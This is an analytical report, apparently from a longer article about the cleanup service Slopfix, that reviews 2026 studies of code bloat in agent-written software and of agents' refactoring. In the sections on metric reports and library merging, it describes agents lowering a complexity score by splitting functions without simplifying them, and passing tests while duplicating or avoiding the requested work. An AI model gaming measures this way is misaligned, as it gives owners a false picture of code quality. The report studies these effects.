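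A smaller study, *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Sahraoui, 2026), found that code quality stayed largely stable. It compared snapshots of 50 long-lived Java and Python projects from three periods: before language models, when developers might have been using them, and after agents had left detectable traces. In the agent period, the projects had fewer code smells (patterns that suggest a design problem) and a lower estimated repair time, both relative to their size. Their structure generally grew more slowly, particularly the number of files.

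Neither finding fits the simple account that code becomes bloated once a project adopts agents. Long-lived projects have survived partly because somebody maintains them, so they may be the least likely to show neglect. They are good evidence that agents need not ruin a codebase with attentive owners, but we can't infer much from them about an application that one person built in a month by describing it to an agent.

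Commercial software is harder to study because its code is private, but Software Improvement Group, a Dutch-founded consultancy that rates code for large organisations, sees a lot of it. Its *State of Software 2026* (2026) compares AI-written and human-written Java on a five-star scale for maintainability and concludes that the AI code is less maintainable, especially in large systems. AI code can still earn a good rating, but it does so less often as the amount of code grows. In Niemeyer and Wessel's open-source projects, by contrast, code debt accelerated in the smaller ones.

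The company uses a classifier to distinguish AI-generated code from human code, based on more than 90 features of style, such as indentation and line length. The company reports an accuracy of over 95%, but the classifier labelled only 1.9% of the enterprise code it analysed as AI-generated, so even a small error rate matters. If it caught 95% of AI code but wrongly flagged 1% of human code, about half of the code it labelled as AI would be human. Random errors of this kind would shrink the difference between the groups. Errors that depend on style could create a false difference, for example if the classifier tends to mistake verbose human code for AI code.

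The same publication reports that 86% of code falls below the company's recommended maintainability rating. On these figures, with AI's share at around 1.9%, people must have written nearly all of that code.

Software Improvement Group also rated three well-known systems that agents had built or helped to build. FastRender, a browser engine of more than 3 million lines that a swarm of agents wrote in a week, scored 1.1 out of 5 for maintainability. Claude's C Compiler, also the work of AI alone, scored similarly. OpenClaw, which people built with AI while staying involved, scored much higher. FastRender is a clear example of an agent-built codebase that nobody tidied, but three hand-picked systems can't establish that human involvement made the difference. The company also sells the monitoring software that produced the ratings.

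### Heavy users and the problem of cause

GitClear's other 2026 study, *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), complicates the company's account of decline. It used logs from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to measure each developer's AI use, then compared developers' output over 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. On GitClear's measure of durable code, meaning substantial changes that last, non-users scored 221 a week, regular users 938 and the few heaviest users 3,084. Regular users also wrote about four times as much test code as non-users.

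Regular AI users also churned far more code, rewriting or deleting 87 lines a week soon after writing them, against 9 for non-users. Harding puts the ratio at 9.4. Regular users copied 4.1 times as many lines, but their total output was 4.2 times as large, so they copied no more in proportion to what they produced. This does not fit well with a simple claim that AI makes people duplicate code. Harding attributes the result to the keenest users in late 2025 being mostly senior developers, who spot duplicates and remove them, and expects duplication to look worse once juniors catch up in using AI. This is a guess, but it can be tested. GitKraken's *The AI Multiplier Effect* acknowledges that the research inferred seniority from behaviour without checking job titles.

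If a team produces four times as much code with the same share of copies, it has four times as many copies to find, but the percentage that Slopfix could cut would be unchanged. Durable code may also be unnecessary, because a redundant function can last for years if nobody notices it.

When Harding compared regular AI users with their own output 12 months earlier, the fourfold advantage shrank to about 25%. Most of the advantage came from who was using AI. Regular users may be more experienced, or they may work at start-ups, where the median developer produces 89% more durable code than at large enterprises. They may also use AI in weeks when they were going to get a lot done anyway.

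Trends over time have the same weakness. Between 2023 and 2026, AI tools spread, but companies also started new projects, hired and dismissed people, and changed how they worked. An upturn in those years could have come from any of these changes. The interrupted time series improves on the plain comparison because it accounts for a project's existing trend, but it still can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that happened around the same date.

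A better design compares people who adopted AI at different times. In an invented example, two teams both start with duplicates in 8% of their code. One adopts a coding agent in March and reaches 14% by the end of the year, while the other doesn't use one and reaches 11%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the first team's entire 6-point rise to the agent. But the second team rose 3 points without an agent, so a better estimate of the agent's effect is 3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, or staggered difference-in-differences when the adoption dates vary.

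He and colleagues used the staggered version at their enterprise. In their stricter model, the calculation looks like this:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + month's general level + β × (uses AI: 0 or 1) + error

Controlling for each developer's own level removes differences in productivity between developers, and controlling for each month's level removes whatever affected everyone at once. β then measures the change that accompanies a developer's own move to AI. The method assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. The researchers found flat trends before adoption, which supports this assumption, but if a developer changed other habits on the day they adopted AI, β would still include the effects of those changes.

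A simple estimate put the average effect of adoption at about 42% more pull requests. Removing the general level of each month cut that to about 22%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and his colleagues think those two methods understate an effect that grows with practice, and their main estimate, at the level of use in April 2026, is 46%. All of these estimates are well below the doubling in the company's monthly totals. Nobody has yet applied the same corrections to GitClear's 81% rise in duplication, which would be much smaller if they reduced it in the same proportion.

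The main estimates concern output. The company-wide fall in human review is a trend that He and colleagues describe without trying to assign a cause. Chen and Stratton's result on review is stronger evidence about cause because they compared firms that adopted agents at different times.

The closest thing to causal evidence on code quality is an earlier study by He and other researchers, who applied the staggered design to open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to Sawada and colleagues' summary, development sped up at first, while warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and complexity by 41% over the longer term. It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI tools leave some projects in a worse state, and that the trend in GitClear's records is not entirely coincidence.

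### How much of it could go

These studies count changes, compare functions, track repairs or rate maintainability. None measures how much of a codebase a team could remove, which is what Slopfix's 65% figure describes, and their results can't be soundly converted into a number of surplus lines.

The 81% rise in duplication is the figure most likely to mislead, because it is large and appears near the 65% figure in the article that quotes both. It is a rate of increase, so it could describe a project that went from 10% duplicated code to 18%, or one that went from 1% to just under 2%. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives actual levels, with copied code rising from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. If a whole codebase contained copies at the 2025 rate and a team could delete every copied line, which no team could, the codebase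 would shrink by 18%.

Other kinds of bloat would add to this, since GitClear's count leaves out dead code, hand-written versions of existing libraries, and code that repeats existing logic in different words. Its data also come largely from commercial teams, who probably keep their code tidier than a lone vibe coder does. A much larger cut is possible in a neglected project, but the records give no reason to think that 65% is typical. The "up 81%" figure doesn't support it either, because it measures an increase, while 65% is a share of the code removed.

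Sawada and colleagues cite a study of agents' pull requests in which 9.9% of the methods that agents wrote were deleted during review, before the code was merged. (A method is a function that belongs to a larger unit of code.) Slopfix is concerned with the surplus code that reviewers missed or never saw.

A direct measurement would not be especially hard to design. Researchers could pick AI-written applications at random, record what each one does, have engineers remove as much code as the tests allow, and publish the line counts for all of them, including those that shrank little. Saplin's media player, at 31.7%, is a single case, chosen by its owner. Slopfix is better placed than most researchers to improve on it, because its free analysis also covers the repositories that the team turns down.

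## What experiments show when agents build on their own code

Repository records show that duplication rose as AI tools spread, but they can't explain why an agent would write a new date formatter when the project already has three. Several research groups have offered explanations, and in 2026 some of them ran experiments in which agents had to keep extending their own code.

### Why agents add code instead of reusing it

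The usual argument is that an agent sees only the parts of a codebase it opens, and its users judge the result by whether the current request works. The agent also doesn't have to deal with the consequences later, because the next request often goes to a new session with no memory of this one. A programmer who adds a fourth date formatter may have to change all four next year, so they have good reason to spend ten minutes looking for the other three.

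Most people who make this argument stress one part of it. Tom's Hardware blamed the agent's limited view of the code, which can outgrow its immediate memory. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) puts more weight on how people judge the work. It argues that agents go mainly by whether their tests pass, which doesn't measure growing complexity. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points to the lack of later consequences, though it is criticising how researchers test agents. Many of those tests start from code that people wrote, so the agent never has to build on its own early design decisions.

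*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem. It uses "agentic entropy" for the way agents' updates drift from a system's intended design, and "agentic technical debt" for the resulting mismatches. As those mismatches become harder to see, developers also lose their understanding of the system, which presumably makes the next mismatch harder to catch.

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents look at existing code and reuse it. They built 75 chains of five requests each on five established Python libraries. An agent handled each request in a fresh session, with its own earlier code still in place. Each request had a reference solution that called certain existing functions, so the researchers could check whether the agent called the same functions and whether it had opened the code that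 contained them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and three Chinese models, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3.

Agents duplicated code even when they had read functions they could have reused. In every set-up, they read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions they had written earlier. Yet the share of those functions that they called fell from an average of 83.9% at the second request to 69.1% at the fifth, even though the instructions listed the functions and encouraged reuse. Agents missed more of the library's original code, reading 83.6% of the relevant parts at the first request and only 35.4% at the fifth. Their reuse of that code fell much less, perhaps because they could copy the calls from their own earlier work.

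By the fifth request, 50.8% of the chains contained logic that the agent had rewritten when it could have called an existing function, up from 13.8% after the first. The duplicates seem to have built up at a fairly steady rate. The count is cumulative, so a chain with one duplicate is counted from then on. If each request added a first duplicate to 13.8% of the chains that still had none, the total after five would be 1 − 0.862⁵, or about 52%. The share of tests that agents passed barely changed, so an owner who looked only at test results wouldn't have noticed the duplication.

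Ma and colleagues also varied what the instructions told Qwen3.7-plus about its earlier work. When the instructions contained nothing about it, the model reused 30.0% of its own relevant functions. Including the complete source code made no difference (29.2%), but a short list of the functions and what each one did raised reuse to 67.8%. Only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the increase. Either way, adding both takes little effort. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* found no benefit from describing a codebase's layout, and an index of functions may be more useful in a guardrail file. Even with the list, 69.3% of the chains contained a duplicate by the end.

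### How SlopCodeBench measures the decline

SlopCodeBench, the benchmark behind Sebastian's figures on verbose code, tests agents on longer projects that they start from scratch. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 programming problems and divided them into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and its code from the previous checkpoint, but no tests and no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and work with that choice at later checkpoints.

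In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint requires simple text searches in Python files. Later ones add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start will have to rewrite much of it twice.

The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

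verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that repeat other code ÷ all lines of code

The researchers wrote 137 rules to catch habits such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once. A line that breaks several rules counts once.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds roughly one more. The researchers give every function a "mass" and then calculate how much of the total belongs to the complex ones:

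mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines in the function)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines, each with a complexity of 4, and one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20. Each small function has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, so the ten total 160. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. The program's erosion is 200 ÷ 360, or 0.56.

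Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models: Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6; OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Codex, 5.3 Codex, 5.3 Spark, 5.4, 5.4 Mini and 5.5; and Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. None solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. The scoring is strict because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When only the tests of the main functions are counted, Opus 4.6 passed 67.3% of checkpoints.

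Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one clear example, Opus 4.7 wrote a program for managing computing resources whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function had to read seven command-line options, and Opus wrote the same pair of branches for each one, though a single shared helper would have been enough. Across all the runs, duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations, which indicate wasteful code, hardly changed.

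For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories that people maintain, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Projects where verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
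| Projects where erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in averages is large and holds for both obscure and famous repositories. Sebastian quoted lower figures for verbosity, but the ratio was about the same. The rates of increase are harder to compare because a step for an agent adds a whole new set of features to a small program, while a step for a human repository is the gap between two sampled commits in a project that may be large and decades old. The rules also somewhat favour human code, since the researchers wrote them to catch wasteful patterns that agents produce. The last two rows show that human code got more verbose over time nearly as often as agents' code did, though by much less.

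An average verbosity of 44% is close to the 42% of repetitive or needless code in the invented breakdown of Slopfix's example. A team could not necessarily delete 44% of the lines, because a clone measure normally counts both copies of a repeated passage when only one can be removed, and flagged lines often need rewriting rather than deletion.

### Better instructions and newer models

The agents in that comparison received instructions to solve the specification but none about quality. Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. In one, they asked the agent to plan before coding. In the other, called "anti-slop", they asked it to avoid oversized functions, needless defensive checks, trivial wrappers and the like.

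The anti-slop prompt cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The average human repository has more erosion than that and almost the same verbosity. But with both prompts, the code still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as without them. The only exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, where the code improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and the anti-slop prompt lowered the share of fully solved checkpoints by 2.4 percentage points. A better start may be enough for a project of eight checkpoints, but the rate of decline matters more for one that an agent will extend every day for two years.

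Chapados and colleagues got a much stronger result by measuring the code while the agent worked. After every turn that changed the code, their software listed any functions the agent had just edited that had a complexity above 6, and prompted the agent to bring them under the limit. A control group received the same reminders without the measurements. The researchers tested this on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash.

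With the reports, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. In the control group, it ended at 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for GLM and 0.70 for Luna. Haiku was already down to 0.05 because the bare reminder had been enough. So, at least on this measure, the decline that Orlanski and colleagues found can be avoided when agents extend their own code.

Agents can lower erosion without simplifying the program's logic, though. In the example above, splitting the 100-line function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less would take erosion from 0.56 to zero. Chapados and colleagues checked for this by putting functions that the program used only once back into the code that called them. For DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. The programs did get somewhat simpler, since total branching fell by 14% to 21% and verbosity improved. The reports had no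 detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed, although the researchers couldn't rule out a small loss on SlopCodeBench when they added reports on test coverage.

Splitting a function removes no lines and usually adds a few, so a codebase can become less eroded while it grows. The newest models have improved more on verbosity, which is closer to what Slopfix is paid to reduce. Snorkel AI, which helped pay for the research, has a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* with scores for several models released since the paper. The four newer models below ran at the leaderboard's highest effort setting.

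| Code written by | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.5, the best in the paper | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 6 Sol | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| People (average of 473 repositories) | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

GPT 6 Astra's code was less verbose than the average human repository, which no model in the paper achieved. Erosion has hardly improved, and GPT 6 Sol did worse than GPT 5.5 on both measures. Effort also seems to matter. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 had an erosion score of 0.70 and a verbosity score of 0.35, but the cleaner code produced at higher effort cost about four times as much per checkpoint.

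These scores are uncertain, partly because the leaderboard doesn't name the prompt behind each row. Its three rows for GPT 5.4 match the paper's results for three different prompts, so a newer model's low verbosity could be partly due to its prompt. The leaderboard also lists 82.6% of GPT 6 Astra's lines as flagged by the rules, which is impossible if, as another column shows, flagged and copied lines together make up only 15.8%.

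### What the next agent inherits

SlopCodeBench can show that code is getting untidier, but each checkpoint also adds a new and possibly harder task. When an agent fails at the fifth checkpoint, its own earlier code may be the cause, or the fifth task may be difficult. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-Maintain, an experiment designed to separate these two causes.

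They took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes in each sequence twice. In one attempt it starts from the code that the project's developers had at that point, and in the other from the code that it produced itself at the earlier steps. The task, the agent and the hidden tests are the same both times. If Y is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, the effect of building on the agent's own history is:

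Δ = average of (Y from the agent's own code − Y from the developers' code)

A negative Δ means the agent did worse on its own code. The researchers ran five coding systems (Mini-SWE-Agent, Agentless, SE-Agent, OpenHands and Claude Code), each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. On the first tasks, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in favour of the agents' side, so the gaps on later tasks are unlikely to be chance.

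All ten combinations solved fewer later tasks when they started from their own code. The cost could come from code that is harder to extend, or from inherited test failures, meaning faults from an earlier task that the agent left in place. To tell these apart, Pan and colleagues divided the pairs according to whether the agent's starting code passed all the tests from earlier tasks:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Δ, new task solved | Δ, new task solved and all earlier tests pass |
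|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

About 92% of the loss on new tasks came from inherited code that was already failing, when the middle column is weighted by the number of pairs. When the earlier tests passed, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. After the researchers removed the few tasks that they couldn't check or that the agent's earlier changes had already completed, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code by the stricter standard, again within the margin of error.

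One example shows how a fault spreads. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek, had to add a function that reads a text file's changes from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task needed similar logic elsewhere, and the agent found and reused its faulty version, so it failed that task too. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' code. Reusing code usually reduces bloat, but here writing the logic again would have been safer.

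This result gives a prospective Slopfix client some reason for doubt, because a careful cleanup leaves existing faults in place and Slopfix's warranty doesn't cover them. If unrepaired faults are the main burden on future work, removing two thirds of a codebase's lines could leave most of that burden. The behaviour inventory might help more than the deletion if the engineers note what fails as well as what works.

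SWE-Maintain is a weak test of bloat, however. Half of its projects had fewer than 1,744 lines, the developers' version of a typical change touched 17 lines, and no agent inherited more than two of its own changes, so duplicated code had little chance to build up. The agents also never saw the hidden tests, so they didn't know what they had broken, and in 28% of the cases with inherited failures the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step. Code that fails its tests may also be badly organised, in which case the poor organisation accounts for some of the 7.6 points. The comparison also covers only agents, and a person might find the same code much harder to work with.

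### Passing code that still causes trouble

In an earlier experiment, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about code that passes its tests. They started with 1,377 real issues from four existing benchmarks. For each issue, they deleted the contents of the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests and didn't already fix the issue. An agent then tried to fix each remaining issue twice, once in the rewritten code and once in the human original.

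Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to professional codebases. Scores fell most on refactoring tasks, by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 4.1 for bug fixes. This matters for a business that uses agents to refactor other agents' code.

Differences in design could explain why Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage where Pan and colleagues found none. Patel and colleagues used older models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) and often set bigger tasks. Their follow-up issues came from functions the agent had rewritten, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain had nothing to do with the earlier ones. Both experiments could also favour the human code, because it is public and the models may have seen it in training.

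The two experiments may disagree less than they appear to, because in both the next agent seems to have failed mainly because of what the earlier code did, and less because of how tidy it was. The clearest sign of trouble that Patel and colleagues found in the agents' code was a small change in how it checked input or handled errors. For example, an agent's function might quietly return an empty value where the original had raised an error. Such changes are faults in behaviour that the existing tests missed. They raised the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed by a factor of 1.83, though the researchers could trace only about a fifth of the failures they examined to this cause.

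The usual measures of tidiness were poor predictors in all three experiments. Patel and colleagues found that the complexity and length of the rewritten code did not help explain which follow-up tasks failed. None of the six properties that Pan and colleagues examined predicted when an agent's own passing code would hinder it. In SlopCodeBench, the correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.018. The program's total number of lines was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.21 with the next pass rate and 0.50 with the next checkpoint's cost. But programs get longer as their specifications do, so length may only be a proxy for difficulty.

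Nobody has yet compared agents' technical debt with developers' across a large number of real issue fixes. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do so in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. The title suggests what they expect to find, but the paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the researchers have results, so it can't yet support that conclusion. They plan to draw on 628,000 issues from 450 established projects. They will return each project to its state before a fix and have an agent write its own fix using GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b or Kimi K2.5. Code analysis tools will then compare the debt in the two versions. The study will use only fixes from before 2021, to keep AI-written code out of the human side. To estimate how debt would grow over several releases, the researchers will add the differences from individual fixes to the project's real history.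 Because every fix will start from the developers' code, the study won't be able to detect the inherited failures that accounted for most of the harm in SWE-Maintain.

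## Whether agents can refactor safely

The agents in those experiments added features or fixed faults, whereas Slopfix uses agents mainly to remove code. Critics of the launch found it ironic that agents should undo agents' work. An agent could fail at the job by choosing changes that do little good, such as renaming variables, or by breaking the application while making a good change.

### What agents choose to change

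*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to 1,613 open-source Java projects. It found 51,412 refactorings, using a tool that compares successive versions of a program, and focused on the 3,907 commits whose messages stated an aim to refactor. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of all the commits, so the results mostly describe one product.

Researchers often say that agents tend to make superficial edits. Sawada and colleagues cite a study in which Ottenhof and colleagues found that agents' refactorings were mainly surface changes, such as adding annotations (labels that give tools extra information about the code). Horikawa and colleagues' figures support a milder version of this claim. Edits that stay inside a function made up 27.6% of agents' refactorings and 24.4% of people's. Agents' most common operation was renaming a variable, at 7.6%,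 compared with 3.3% for people.

Agents and people differed more in their reasons for refactoring. A language model classified the purpose of each commit, and removing duplication was the main purpose of only 1.1% of the agents' commits. The figure for people was 13.7%, but it comes from older research at Microsoft, so the two are only roughly comparable. Agents also tend to do what they are asked, and users may rarely ask them to look for duplicates. Even so, agents seem to do little merging of copies unprompted, and that was the largest item in the invented breakdown of Slopfix's example.

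Horikawa and colleagues also found that refactorings shortened the affected class (a group of related functions and data) by a median of about 15 lines when they changed both a function's contents and how other code calls it. The researchers didn't measure the size of the whole project, so they can't rule out that some of those lines moved to a new class. The median change in the number of code smells was zero, though a few commits removed many.

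Agents make more substantial changes when they have a list of specific problems. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 programming-contest solutions twice, once with only an instruction to improve maintainability and once with that instruction and a tool from the company CodeScene that reports each code smell and its location. Without the tool, 41% of the agent's refactorings in Java and 57% in Python were variable renames. With it, the share that moved part of a function into a new one rose from 6% to 45% in Java and from 5% to 24% in Python.

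The share of files that improved and still passed their tests rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. However, the researchers measured improvement with the same score the agent was trying to raise, and one of them works at CodeScene. The new functions also introduced problems. In Java, cases of functions with too many parameters, which excessive merging can also cause, rose from 1,080 to 4,825.

These studies describe what agents change, but they don't compare it with what an experienced developer would have changed in the same code. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, made that comparison with 100 large refactorings that developers had carried out in 87 repositories. On average, each one touched 91.5 files and 2,605 lines. The researchers returned each project to its earlier state and gave an agent either a detailed description of the refactoring or just a focus area, in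 about 38 characters. They then checked the result with the project's tests and with about 81 rules per task, which looked for patterns that the developers had added or removed:

alignment = share of rules satisfied if the tests hold up, and 0 if they don't

The tests hold up if the results are no worse than those of the original code or the developers' version, whichever is lower. An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 rules scores 75%, or nothing if it breaks the tests. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the five models:

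| What GPT-5.2 worked from | Average alignment |
|---|---:|
| A detailed description | 69.6% |
| A focus area and several plans, from which a judge chose the closest to the real refactoring | 20.6% |
| A focus area and one plan of its own | 15.1% |
| A focus area only | 7.9% |

A low score doesn't prove that the agent chose badly, because a project may need several refactorings and the developers made only one. But when Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the agents' changes, they found some poor choices. One agent fixated on a typo in a class name and ignored the rest of the focus area. Another avoided updating hundreds of import statements by adding a compatibility layer, which makes a codebase longer.

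### How often the changes break something

Even with a detailed description, the agents in *CodeTaste* often broke the tests. GPT-5.2 kept them passing in 76% of tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits, whereas Sonnet often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository.

*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test, with 170 refactorings in seven programming languages. The refactorings changed an average of 11.5 files, and experts had rewritten every description so that it fully specified the task. GPT-5.2 again did best, but it completed only 41.2% of the tasks, and 21.8% with a more basic set of tools.

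The agents usually found the central files but stopped before updating others that still relied on the old arrangement. Lee warned vibe coders about this kind of half-finished refactoring. It is a nuisance, but tests tend to expose it, and an engineer can then send the agent back to finish.

Agents that attempt more refactoring also break more code. In Hagatulah and colleagues' experiment, the agent couldn't see the tests. Without the CodeScene tool, its refactored programs passed those tests in 62% of cases in C++, 77% in Java and 82% in Python. With the tool, the rates were 2 to 9 percentage points lower. Overall, the tool made a successful refactoring less likely on files that started in poor condition. Slopfix's clients presumably have a lot of code like that.

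*RefAgent* (2025) reports better results when several agents work together, with a median unit-test pass rate of 90% and a median compilation rate of 87% across eight projects.

All these rates probably overstate the risk today. Hagatulah and colleagues used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2. The same kinds of failure may persist even if the rates fall, particularly agents' tendency to stop before updating every file.

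### Merging copies and deleting dead code

General refactoring often leaves a codebase about as long as it was. The developers' own changes in *CodeTaste* removed 1,415 lines on average and added 1,190, a net reduction of 225. Slopfix needs much larger reductions, so experiments on merging and deleting code are more relevant.

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, tested something very close to Slopfix's job. They had AI write groups of programs that were variations on one idea, and then asked agents to merge the overlapping code into a shared library. They judged the result by its description length:

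description length = −log p(library) − sum of log p(program, given the library)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the code. Long or unusual code has a low probability and therefore a high description length. Measuring length this way discourages an agent from making the programs short but unreadable.

A successful merger should reduce the total amount of code. Instead, the total rose in all 12 groups of repositories with reported results, to between 120% and 910% of the original, and in most cases every test still passed. Sometimes an agent wrote a shared library, imported it and then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them. Tests can't detect that kind of failure because the program still works. A line count would, and Slopfix would earn nothing for the work.

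The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, both now old models. Even with these models, the researchers got much better results on short contest programs with a different procedure. For each small group of similar programs, their system generated eight rewrites, rejected any that passed fewer tests than the original, and kept the one with the lowest description length. If no rewrite qualified, it left the programs alone. The code shrank by 34%, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and the pass rate rose by about 6 percentage points to 91%. A cleanup team could use the same approach and have agents attempt each merger several times, since an extra attempt costs little.

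*RepoClean* (2026) tests how well agents remove dead code, using 200 cleanup tasks from 34 Python repositories. It puts code that developers had deleted back into newer versions of the same projects and keeps only the cases where this makes working tests fail. Agents removed much less of the obsolete code when they weren't explicitly asked to clean up. The failing tests also gave them a clue that ordinary dead code doesn't provide.

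*DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a specialised detector in which a small model picks out suspicious lines and a larger one classifies them as dead or live. It achieved an F1 score above 94%, well ahead of GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of flagged code that is dead with the share of dead code that the detector finds. If both were 94%, about 6 of every 100 flagged items would still be in use, so somebody would have to check each one before deleting it.

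### Why passing tests isn't enough

Suppose a shop has separate functions for the delivery charge on web orders and phone orders, and an agent merges them:

```
Before
  webDelivery(total)      free if total ≥ $50, otherwise $5
  phoneDelivery(total)    free if total > $50, otherwise $5

After
  delivery(total)         free if total ≥ $50, otherwise $5
```

The existing tests cover phone orders of $20, $49, $51 and $80, and the merged function passes all four. But a customer who phones in an order for exactly $50, the only total that gives a different result, used to pay $5 for delivery and now pays nothing. Even if the old rule was a mistake, the owner wouldn't know that it had changed.

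In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often LLM refactorings change a program's behaviour. They asked six models to simplify or speed up small Python programs, which produced 3,538 analysable refactorings. They ran the old and new versions of each program on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour.

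Between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed behaviour, depending on the model. Of the 933 that did, 202 passed every existing test. If all the refactorings that preserved behaviour also passed, about 7% of those that passed had changed behaviour. The existing tests missed the same share of changes, 22%, in the collection with about 21 tests per problem as in the one with three, perhaps because the extra tests covered much the same cases.

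Models asked to simplify code changed its behaviour in about 26% of cases, as often as when they were asked to speed it up. These were mostly old models, and they had one attempt with no chance to run the code, so current agents should do considerably better. But a Slopfix job could involve more than 200 small steps, and if 1% of the steps that passed their tests contained an undetected change in behaviour, the client would receive about two such changes.

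### Stronger checks

Dristi and Dwyer's method, differential fuzzing, is a form of the randomised testing that Luu prefers. A single difference in output proves that the old and new versions aren't equivalent. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement doesn't rule out differences on untested inputs, so the choice of inputs matters. If phone orders range from one cent to $500, there are 50,000 possible totals, and 2,000 random ones have only about a 4% chance of including $50.00. A better generator would look for limits in the code and try values at and around them, such as $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01. For a function this simple, a computer could also quickly try all 50,000 totals and show whether the two versions agree on every one.

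Most functions accept far too many inputs for engineers to compare the original and refactored code on every one. Many also depend on a database, the current time or another company's server, so the engineers would have to give both versions identical data and ignore harmless differences such as timestamps. This is easy for a date formatter but takes considerable work for a checkout system.

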